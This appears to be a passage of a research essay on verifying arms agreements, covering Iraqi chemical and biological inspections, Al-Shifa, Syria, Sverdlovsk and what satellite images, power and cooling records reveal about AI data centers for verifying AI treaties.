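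Twenty-one experts from seven countries, including Russia and China, met in October and unanimously judged all the data "conclusive and valid". They agreed that the VX products conflicted with Iraq's declaration. But they could not explain why many of the later samples contained unidentified compounds absent from the first set. The fragments may have had different histories, or somebody may have treated them between the two visits. The experts recommended asking Iraq where the fragments came from and what had happened to them.

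The evidence against Iraq's alcohol story was stronger than the evidence for VX. Three laboratories found signs of decontamination, but only one identified VX products, in a single round of sampling. The American chemists had rechecked their work for contamination, which makes the finding more credible, but confirmation by an independent laboratory would have been better. Later, after it emerged that UNSCOM's Baghdad laboratory held a tiny amount of VX among its testing materials, Russian officials hinted that inspectors might have used it to fabricate evidence, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

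### The soil sample from Al-Shifa

On August 20, 1998, US cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa 13 days earlier, and US officials said the factory had ties to Osama bin Laden and to nerve gas production. Their physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent working for the CIA had secretly taken near the plant. According to CBS News' *Sudan Plant*, officials said the soil contained EMPTA, a VX precursor, and that EMPTA's only known use was making nerve agent. Sudan said the factory made medicines.

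EMPTA would have been close to a unique signature if it had no other use and the sample really contained it. Within a week, the OPCW disputed the claim that EMPTA had no legitimate commercial use, according to a New York Times report relayed by the World Socialist Web Site (1998), a Trotskyist outlet hostile to the strike. The Convention places EMPTA's chemical family on Schedule 2, among the chemicals with some legitimate uses. This objection weakened the evidence but didn't explain the sample, since nobody publicly identified an innocent source of EMPTA near the factory.

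The laboratory's identification was also hard to assess. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) noted that US officials had released almost no details beyond the claim, and that the laboratory had reportedly analyzed the soil a month after it was collected. Outside chemists could not check which technique the laboratory had used, whether it had run clean samples for comparison, or whether the soil also contained EMPA, which forms when EMPTA breaks down. An insecticide called fonofos, which the Convention exempts by name, has a structure similar to EMPTA's. A good laboratory can distinguish the two, but outsiders could not confirm that this one had.

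The public also had to trust that the agent had taken the soil where he said he had, and that nobody had contaminated or switched it on the way to the laboratory. Because the sample came from outside the factory, even a perfect analysis could not have shown whether the plant had made EMPTA, stored it or had nothing to do with it. Sudan asked the UN Security Council to send investigators, but the United States opposed the request.

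The factory's owner, Salah Idris, commissioned his own tests from Thomas Tullius, who chaired Boston University's chemistry department. Tullius oversaw an analysis of samples from 13 locations at the ruined plant, including an intact septic tank that had collected chemicals from the whole site. The World Socialist Web Site (1999) reported that several laboratories found neither EMPTA nor EMPA. The owner paid for the study, which took place after the bombing and could not rule out a small store of chemicals that had never leaked. But EMPA lasts long enough that a plant making EMPTA in quantity should probably have left some in its drains.

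Errors in handling or testing can greatly weaken the evidence from a positive report. The hypothetical trace from earlier appears at half of cheating sites and at 1 in 1,000 innocent ones, a likelihood ratio of 500. Suppose that errors produce a false positive in 5 percent of the samples that do not contain the trace. The chance of a positive report is then about 52.5 percent at a cheating site and 5.1 percent at an innocent one, so the ratio falls to about 10. If the odds of cheating start at 1 to 20, a positive report raises them to only about 1 to 2, instead of 25 to 1. The ratio falls because most positive reports from innocent sites are now errors, even though the chemical is as distinctive as before.

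The US government never withdrew its claim about Al-Shifa. In 1999, however, it released Idris's frozen assets after he challenged the freeze in court.

### Syria's declaration, from 2013 to 2026

Syria joined the Convention in the autumn of 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. It declared 41 chemical facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025). Its declared chemicals were out of the country by 2014, and the OPCW later verified their destruction. The OPCW had vouched only for the stocks and sites that Syria declared, though some social media users took this as proof that Syria had disarmed completely.

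Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration and eventually listed 26 unresolved issues. In *Progress in the elimination of the Syrian chemical weapons programme*, Arias (2024) told the Security Council that samples from 2020 to 2023 at two declared sites contained chemicals that inspectors had not expected from Syria's account of the work there. The samples were evidence that the declaration was wrong, but inspectors still did not know what was missing or where to look for it. The OPCW has described the years until Assad's fall in December 2024 as a period of "obstruction and deception".

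Syria's new government let inspectors in. Samples from April 2025 contained indicators of nerve agents, and the UK government said the evidence came from a previously undeclared site. In August 2025, inspectors sampled deteriorating buried barrels. Laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product, and further samples in January 2026 contained a second agent. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) does not identify either agent. It also reports that 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location in the Aleppo area and that the Syrian army opened an investigation.

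The largest discovery came in May 2026, when inspectors visiting undeclared locations found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reported that some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta. Syria declared 42 of the bombs and destroyed them, and the OPCW verified their destruction in August. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), an article from Syria's state news agency, reported that this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. In early November, inspectors found what they believe is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons.

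Laboratory work was only part of this progress. Between March 2025 and May 2026, the OPCW collected 19 samples, interviewed former weapons experts, and received tens of thousands of pages of documents. Most importantly, it could visit places that Assad's government had never declared. For a decade, residues had given inspectors good reason to distrust Syria, but the inspectors did not find the bombs until a government was willing to help.

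As of May 2026, 19 of the 26 issues were still open, and the OPCW had information that more than 100 additional locations might have been involved in chemical weapons work. Its teams had visited just over 20. After Assad fell, Israeli aircraft bombed known chemical weapons stockpiles, which may have destroyed evidence. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today that he does not expect the country ever to produce a completely accurate declaration.

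## What happened when a weapons program left no clear trace?

Nuclear and chemical inspectors could usually name a substance that an innocent site should not contain, but biological inspectors often cannot. The bacterium that causes anthrax occurs naturally in soil and livestock in many countries, and laboratories grow it to make vaccines. A fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, can produce yeast, vaccines or weapons, and its operators can sterilize it afterward. Weighing stocks also helps little, because a single vial of bacteria can start a new batch.

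The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, allows members to hold microbes and toxins only in types and quantities that they can justify for peaceful or protective uses. The Soviet Union joined but secretly expanded its biological weapons program. Iraq signed in 1972 but did not ratify until June 1991, after it had already built biological weapons.

### The animal-feed factory at Al Hakam

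In April 1991, Iraq told the UN that it had no biological weapons. The next month it declared a fermentation plant at Al Hakam, in the desert southwest of Baghdad. Iraq said the plant was for making vaccines or single-cell protein, an animal-feed supplement made from microbes such as yeast. UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme*, a history by the body that replaced UNSCOM, describes how this explanation developed over the next four years.

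UNSCOM's inspectors first visited Al Hakam in September and October 1991. The plant had three separate areas on a site of 3 by 6 kilometers, far more space than a feed factory needs. The inspectors reported, correctly, that it could be the planned next stage of a weapons program, but they could not prove it.

They also found many other oddities, which UNSCOM reported to the Security Council in April 1995 in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). The animal house had expensive filters for both incoming and outgoing air. No foreign contractor or supplier had ever visited the site, and Iraq had named a different site on the import papers for one fermenter. Iraq claimed the plant would be one of the world's largest of its kind, but could not produce any public announcement of it. When UNSCOM asked for the ventilation plan of a laboratory building, Iraq said it had lost that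 page.

Iraq explained some of these oddities, saying, for example, that the filters stopped the spread of animal diseases. The oddities were also not fully independent of one another, since the state's military industry ran Al Hakam and might have kept any factory secret.

Iraq turned the cover story into a real business. Between 1992 and 1994, the Al Hakam plant made about 20 tonnes of feed supplement from brewery waste, and the University of Baghdad found a version made from alcohol satisfactory for chickens. From 1993 the plant also made 40 to 50 tonnes of biological pesticide a year, and by the end of 1995 it had about 210 employees. Inspectors who arrived without warning could find workers making the declared products. When inspectors sampled a dryer on the feed line, the laboratory found none of the warfare agents it tested for.

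The story's weakness was economic. The plant's director, Rihab Taha, said Iraq needed 200,000 to 250,000 tonnes of single-cell protein a year, but Al Hakam's output over three years was about a ten-thousandth of one year's need. Even the large fermenter Iraq planned would have supplied only about 500 tonnes a year. In The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze*, Richard Spertzel, who led UNSCOM's biological team, said that commercial producers would not bother with tanks of 2,000 or 5,000 liters and that most scoffed at anything below 100,000 liters.

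The pesticide was harder to interpret. It used *Bacillus thuringiensis*, an insect-killing relative of the anthrax bacterium, and Iraq could have adapted the process to anthrax with minor changes. UNSCOM took 27 samples in mid-1995. Almost all the bacteria isolated from them lacked the gene for the insect-killing toxin, which made the product useless as a pesticide, and most of the dried samples consisted of particles small enough to inhale deep into the lungs, the ideal size for a weapon. UNMOVIC later pointed out that the strain may have lost the gene during cultivation, and that the fineness probably came from the clay that workers mixed into the product. The samples were therefore much weaker evidence than they first appeared, although UNMOVIC agreed that the pesticide work was part of the cover.

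### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

UNSCOM found its best evidence in trade records. Bacteria need a nutrient mixture, called growth medium, and hospitals use small amounts of it to identify infections. In 1988, an Iraqi state purchasing agency imported nearly 39 tonnes. Iraq said it had bought the medium for hospitals, which allowed UNSCOM to compare the purchase with what hospitals actually use:

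| | Iraqi hospitals | The 1988 imports |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Under 200 kg a year | Nearly 39,000 kg |
| Package size | Normally 0.1 to 1 kg | 25 to 100 kg |
| Types | Many | A few, not including those hospitals used most |

At 200 kilograms a year, Iraq's hospitals would have needed 195 years to use all the growth medium the country had bought. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years, and it spoils quickly once a package is open. The types Iraq bought were suitable for growing anthrax bacteria and the bacteria that make botulinum toxin, a poison that paralyzes muscles.

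Iraq called the purchase a one-time mistake. But UNSCOM learned that Iraq had bought more medium in 1989 and 1990, while the health ministry continued to order its usual small packages. UNSCOM could find only about 22 of the 39 tonnes. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 to provincial hospitals, and that rioters there had destroyed all of it, along with the records, after the Gulf War. But it had apparently sent none to Baghdad or any other area without riots. It also never resupplied the hospitals that had supposedly lost theirs, although it still had plenty. Iraq produced delivery documents and then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

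Growth medium is an ordinary product, so finding some in Iraq would have been almost as likely without a weapons program as with one (a likelihood ratio close to 1). But the quantity, packaging and choice of types together were close to a unique signature, because hardly any innocent buyer would order 39 tonnes in drums for hospital tests. Iraq's explanation was also specific enough to check against hospital records. A vaguer one, such as future industrial research, would have been harder to check.

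Iraq's other purchases fitted the same pattern. It had bought a dryer that could produce particles 1 to 10 thousandths of a millimeter across, a size suited to spreading an agent through the air but not to making pesticide. It had also tried to order anthrax strains known to be suitable for weapons. Iraq denied this, but the potential supplier confirmed it to UNSCOM.

UNSCOM reviewed these records together in the autumn of 1994 and attempted a material balance for equipment and growth medium. Inspectors then interviewed more than 50 Iraqi staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Britain's Iraq Inquiry quotes UNSCOM's resulting "firm assessment" that Iraq's biological declarations were fundamentally wrong. The material balance was much cruder than those used in nuclear inspections. Inspectors could infer from it that Iraq had probably grown a lot of bacteria, but not which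 bacteria, how much, or whether any were in weapons.

### An admission, then a defection

On July 1, 1995, Iraq first admitted to running an offensive biological weapons program and making two warfare agents at Al Hakam. It did so partly because of the evidence and partly because it wanted the Security Council to lift sanctions. Its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had said in May that Iraq would address the biological question if the prospects for lifting sanctions looked good. According to a second *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), from October, he found UNSCOM's June report encouraging enough to go ahead.

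Iraq gave a new false account along with its admission. It denied putting any agent into weapons, and UNSCOM suspected Iraq of adjusting its production figures to explain the missing growth medium. Iraq submitted this account as its full and final declaration on August 4.

Three days later, General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and for long periods the head of Iraq's weapons programs, left for Jordan. Iraq did not know what he would tell the UN, and on August 17 it withdrew the declaration. It now said it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents just before the Gulf War, and it blamed Kamel for hiding this from the rest of the leadership. On August 20, Iraqi officials sent UNSCOM's chairman to a farm they said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, his team found more than half a million pages of documents, most of them about the nuclear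 program.

Iraq admitted to producing the agents five weeks before the defector left, so his defection did not expose Al Hakam. Trade records had already discredited the story about animal feed and hospitals. The defection did expose the weapons, which the growth medium could not have shown.

Iraq then declared that Al Hakam had made about 6,000 liters of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 liters of anthrax in 1990. It also admitted that the animal feed had been a cover story, meant to save the buildings and equipment and preserve the staff's skills. Iraq demolished the plant under UN supervision in mid-1996.

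UNSCOM did not find physical traces at Al Hakam until that year, when samples from the plant's dump contained raised levels of anthrax spores. In 2003, laboratories working for UNMOVIC matched the spores genetically to the strain that Iraq had declared. Because anthrax also occurs in nature, the match was much stronger evidence than the spores alone, but the laboratories could make it only because Iraq had already named its strain.

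Even after the confession, UNSCOM said in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) that it could not present a material balance for the biological program because neither side of the calculation had a firm basis. A former member of the program later told the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, that about 550 kilograms of the "lost" medium had gone into undeclared anthrax production.

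### The outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. US agencies believed the victims had inhaled spores from a military microbiology facility in the city, which would have pointed to a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention.

The Soviet explanation was plausible, since anthrax infects cattle and people can catch it from meat. Outsiders couldn't check it because they could neither visit the city nor examine the patients. Some also distrusted the accuser, the United States. In 1981, it accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Southeast Asia, based partly on yellow spots that the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and others identified as bee droppings.

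Meselson also looked into Sverdlovsk. In June 1986 he asked an intermediary to renew his request to visit the Soviet Union for information, according to his memorandum that September, *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak*. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented their case in the United States, with clinical details. Meselson publicly called it plausible, though nearly all his information came from the Soviet government, whose conduct was in question.

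In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin said that the military had been responsible, and Russia let Meselson bring a team to the city. The general who headed Yeltsin's committee on the chemical and biological weapons treaties still expressed doubt. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated hospital records, so the team visited cemeteries and asked families where each victim had lived and worked. Two local pathologists had kept tissue from the 1979 autopsies, and this tissue pointed to inhaled spores.

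*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped the victims and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone between the military facility and the city's southern edge. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which ran parallel to the wind shortly before the outbreak. The study concluded that anthrax had escaped from the facility through the air. According to Infection Control Today, nearly 70 residents died up to three miles downwind, and animals died more than 25 miles away. Ken Alibek, a former Soviet weapons scientist, attributed the release to a faulty filter.

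A map of the victims could settle the cause even though single cases could not. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the city's people were in the zone, so each victim had a 1 in 10 chance of being there if meat was the cause, and that the chance was 9 in 10 if the wind was. One victim in the zone then favors the wind by a likelihood ratio of 9, and three favor it by 729 if their cases are independent. The cases might not be independent, since a single butcher could have infected a whole neighborhood. But tainted meat from one shop would not explain why animals had died for miles along the same line.

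The map still did not show what the facility was for, and the Convention allows research on vaccines and other protection. Outsiders learned the purpose mainly from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian drug and vaccine centers that developed weapons. In January 1991, British and American experts visited four of its sites and saw equipment for testing airborne microbes that seemed out of place in civilian research. Their hosts insisted the work was defensive, but the experts left convinced that Pasechnik had told the truth. Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described a program that employed tens of thousands of people.

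The official account of the outbreak lasted 13 years, and PBS reports that the Soviet weapons program continued without slowing throughout the dispute. Russia agreed in principle to reciprocal visits in 1992 but never opened its military biological sites to Western inspectors.

### Why the Convention has no inspectors

A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The convention has no inspection agency equivalent to the IAEA or the OPCW. The Soviet Union rejected inspections during the treaty negotiations. Western governments accepted this partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value, and the United States had already given up its own.

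Iraq shows how large an inspection system might have to be. By October 1995, UNSCOM was monitoring 79 biological sites in Iraq, including 35 research and university sites and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. Its biological team had made more than 150 visits in six months, over 20 of them to Al Hakam, and was watching 22 cameras. Iraq was a single defeated country under sanctions, and the Security Council had given inspectors extraordinary powers there. A worldwide system would have to cover far more sites with much weaker powers.

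From 1995, members tried anyway to negotiate a protocol that would have required governments to declare relevant facilities, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would put biodefense and company secrets at risk, and the talks collapsed. Daley notes that disputes over export controls also played a part, and that the technology made the politics harder because a fermenter has many innocent uses and may stand in a plant full of valuable secrets.

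Al Hakam partly supports both sides of that argument. Four years of inspections, with cameras at the end, did not by themselves expose the cover story. But Iraq had to make declarations, and UNSCOM used them to catch it. Without a protocol, most governments never have to explain a purchase like Iraq's to anyone.

A working group of Biological Weapons Convention members has been discussing verification and other ways to strengthen the treaty since 2023. It met in Geneva in December 2026, when António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned that AI could greatly increase the threat from biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Khotcholava argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) that any new measures should also cover threats to agriculture and materiel. Governments disagree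 even about existing tools. Guterres can investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, but not secret production. In October, Russia and 17 other countries asked him to review the procedure for these investigations, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026).

### How close is the parallel with AI?

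AI chips, like fermenters, are dual-use, and the activity used as cover can be entirely real. The main difference is size. Al Hakam's main fermenters came from a veterinary laboratory and a feed plant, and together they held about 14,500 liters, less than a large road tanker. A data center for a frontier training run would be much harder to hide than a few fermenters. Daley therefore places AI computing somewhere between biology and missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognize.

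Hidden use of a known site, however, may be harder to detect with AI than with biological weapons. Inspectors noticed that Al Hakam made no commercial sense. A data center that serves paying customers has an obvious commercial purpose, and a state could run a forbidden training job there without buying anything unusual. Growth medium was useful evidence because particular types suited particular bacteria and hospitals needed so little of it. Training uses no supply that is as revealing, so inspectors could use purchase records to find missing chips but would learn much less from them about what the declared chips were doing.

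An accident like the one at Sverdlovsk is also less likely to expose a secret AI project. The spores that escaped there infected people downwind, while a training run can finish without affecting anyone outside the building. The closest parallel may be the staff, since large AI projects also need many skilled people who could reveal the work.

Investigators would also have far less time to expose a cover story for AI training. The training run in the earlier illustration takes only 90 days, while Iraq's feed story lasted nearly four years after the first inspection of Al Hakam and the tainted-meat story lasted 13 years. Late exposure was still useful in Iraq because UNSCOM could have the plant demolished, but demolishing a data center would not remove a finished model that the state had already copied elsewhere.

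## What can be seen of an AI data center from outside?

A large AI data center needs a big building, a great deal of electricity, and cooling equipment. Analysts can see most of this from satellites and aircraft, or read about it in public permits. These traces are good evidence of a site's size, but ordinary cloud centers, cryptocurrency mines and some factories share nearly all of them, so none comes close to being unique to AI training.

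### Construction, power, cooling, heat and chips

Construction is visible first. Free satellite images with pixels 10 meters wide are enough to show cleared land and new buildings, and repeated images show how fast work proceeds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. In April 2025 the builder announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel neared completion only in August.

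Analysts can check a schedule against such images, but early images reveal little about what a building is for. An image of the Ajman site from May 2024, before any announcement, shows only two fenced construction yards and some storage units. Even a finished data hall can resemble a warehouse, though a warehouse usually has trucks and loading areas around its edges.

Grid connections and generators indicate how much electricity a site can draw. Most large data centers have a substation, which lowers the voltage of grid power, and rows of diesel generators in case the grid fails, and some also have gas turbines. At its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, the AI company xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began dismantling the extra ones. The photographs settled the matter because the rule limited the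 number of turbines, which can be counted from the air.

Utility records can also help identify a data center, because it draws roughly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings do not. However, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously. So do cryptocurrency mines, which are buildings full of computers that earn digital currency by performing calculations. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, and individual mines reach 500 megawatts.

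Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest using a site's energy use to estimate how many computing operations it has carried out. They caution that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. The estimate would also cover all the site's work, without separating training from inference.

Cooling equipment is a good indicator of a data center's power use, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that maps AI data centers. Its *Methodology* lists cooling, backup generators and substations as the features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories. Cooling can sometimes also distinguish AI from other computing, because AI chips produce so much heat in a small space. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, only two of the three zones at a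 Chinese data center in Inner Mongolia have the cooling capacity that AI would need.

Visible cooling equipment can mislead in both directions. Some Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside, while ordinary cloud centers can have large cooling plants. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used aerial images to confirm the locations of large cloud centers by looking for uniform buildings and visible electrical equipment. AI sites have these features too. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought satellites were unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Horinger suggests that they sometimes can, but it remains difficult. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) had to infer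 which sites were for AI from their power, cooling and layout, because few operators disclose this and a site without an AI label may still contain AI chips.

Thermal cameras can show whether the equipment is running. The satellite company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image with a resolution of 3.5 meters, sharp enough to distinguish active chillers and substations from dormant ones. The data company SynMax flew a thermal drone over a 50-megawatt building whose rooftop cooling was already installed and found the roof uniformly cold, so the building was not yet operating. Ordinary photographs can provide similar evidence. At Horinger, Epoch AI relied on signs of motion in the cooling fans, water vapor above the towers and cars parked outside.

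SatVu's image showed a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Heat indicates that a site is using power, but bitcoin mines and AI data centers both produce it.

Deliveries of AI chips are a more specific sign of an AI data center, because bitcoin mines use a different kind of processor. Wasil and colleagues propose searching customs data for imports far above what a region's declared sites require. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that suppliers' records of other specialized components could help reveal hidden sites. Customs records show that chips entered a country, but not which building they went to or whether the buyer will use them for training or inference. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns the chips doesn't establish where they are.

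Secrecy about a site is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because commercial developers are secretive too. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes American projects that operate for as long as possible under obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC.

### From fans to chips

Epoch AI usually learns about a site from news reports, company announcements or existing databases, then looks for it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched images of the county and found a large area of cleared land. They confirmed the discovery by comparing the buildings there with those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

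Air quality permits often indicate roughly how much power a data center needs. American operators normally need one because diesel backup generators pollute the air, and the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their combined capacity is often close to the site's peak power demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup.

The analysts also count the cooling units and estimate the capacity of each one from its type, its size and its fans. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at the institute, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that they often have little other information about a site's power. Their formula is:

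**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The analysts counted seven cooling towers on one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts under standard conversions.

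Analysts estimate the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. If they don't know the type of chip, they infer it from the chips the owner was acquiring shortly before the building opened. They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

Epoch AI says its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. If the estimate is 200 megawatts, the true figure would usually be between about 140 and 280. The cooling calculation could in theory be wrong by a factor of two, though its results have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of the available reference values. But the analysts had adjusted their model to fit those values, so this is not an independent test. They can also misidentify equipment, as they did at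 a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the hub covered 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI mostly leaves out older sites and American sites that will stay below about 100 megawatts, so the remaining capacity is not necessarily hidden.

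Epoch AI gives these figures for the five largest sites it knew of in late November 2026. Horinger is included for comparison, and the last column divides power by computing capacity:

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.84 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
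| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 0.88 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 0.83 |
| Horinger, China | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 2.10 |

Each of the top three AI data centers by power capacity can draw more than the city of San Diego uses on average, which is about 800 megawatts. Actual consumption at these sites is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

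### How unusual is a site with 100,000 chips?

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each, including the rest of the server. Adding the 14 percent that Epoch AI allows for other computing equipment gives 148 megawatts of IT power. Cooling and other needs would raise the facility's total to roughly 180 to 210 megawatts.

The power needed for a given computing capacity depends heavily on the chips. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing capacity, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 84 megawatts of IT power, and at Horinger's ratio they would need 210 megawatts. An analyst who knows a building's power exactly but has to guess its chips could therefore misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of more than two.

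A site this size is no longer unusual. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the same 2023 research gave a range of 335 to 1,325, and note that this is probably an undercount because it misses many corporate and Chinese facilities. Many of these sites are far smaller than 148 megawatts, but the 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI now tracks average about 159 megawatts of IT power each, or 15.7 gigawatts in total. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site in September 2024 was 100,000 H100-equivalents.

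A trace can therefore lose value as evidence even if analysts get better at detecting it. In 2024, a 100,000-chip site would have stood out anywhere in the world. By late 2026, so many companies had built sites of this size that one more would attract much less attention, unless an agreement required its owner to declare it.

The training run in the earlier illustration needed even less, 10,000 chips for 90 days. At 1.3 kilowatts each, these chips would draw about 13 megawatts, roughly a hundredth of Colossus 2's capacity. Outsiders' ability to find the site would depend heavily on where the agreement set its threshold.

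### Is a large site easy to find?

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that large data centers are discoverable because their owners can hardly hide the massive chillers that protect billions of dollars' worth of equipment. The claim is plausible for sites of hundreds of megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centers down to about 10 megawatts if nobody is trying to hide them. They rely on software by the researcher Joshua Clymer that recognizes data centers in satellite images. The software identified every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones.

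Larger data centers are easier to spot partly because of their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt data center can fit in about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a small building stands out. A 1-megawatt data center usually has an air-cooled chiller, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also use. A 100-kilowatt data center can use the kind of packaged air conditioner found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

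Recognizing a data center in an image is also easier than finding one in a whole country. Software that checked a million buildings and wrongly flagged only 1 in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false alarms, which may be about the number of data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even very large ones may look too generic. The institute's own record is consistent with this, since a news report or an announcement often directed its analysts to the right area, and a state would not announce a secret site.

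Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on one study that used public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also conclude that nobody can fully rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

Small sites matter more if developers can spread a training run across several of them, which Scher and Thiergart expect to become practical. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use, and doubt that power use would reveal a site that small. Partly for this reason, they recommend tracking the chips rather than relying on finding the buildings.

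Other industry makes the search harder. A utility can easily see a continuous load of 10 megawatts, but in a district with a paper mill and a chemical plant, it cannot tell from the size of a load which customer is a data center. Images and power records are more useful together than alone. A building with heavy cooling and a constant load is unlikely to be a warehouse, which would not need so much power. But it could easily be a cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary cloud center, whose computers also draw constant power and need heavy cooling.

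### Who is using it, and for what?

Analysts may not be able to tell who uses a site even after measuring it closely. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Nebraska site has 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, and lists four types of chip. It names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this "speculative". AI companies often rent chips from cloud companies under secret arrangements, so the owner of a building may not be the company training models in it. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and its competitor Anthropic as the user. A site may also have several users at once, or run many jobs in parallel.

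Under the agreement Daley proposes, outside evidence would be most useful for finding hidden sites, because a discovery would give the other party something specific to ask about. A declared site would have the same buildings, substation, chillers and heat whether its operator was serving customers or training a forbidden model, so seeing them would barely change the odds of forbidden training. Only finer measurements, such as how the power varies from second to second, might distinguish the two uses.

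## Can a training run be told apart from other work on the same chips?

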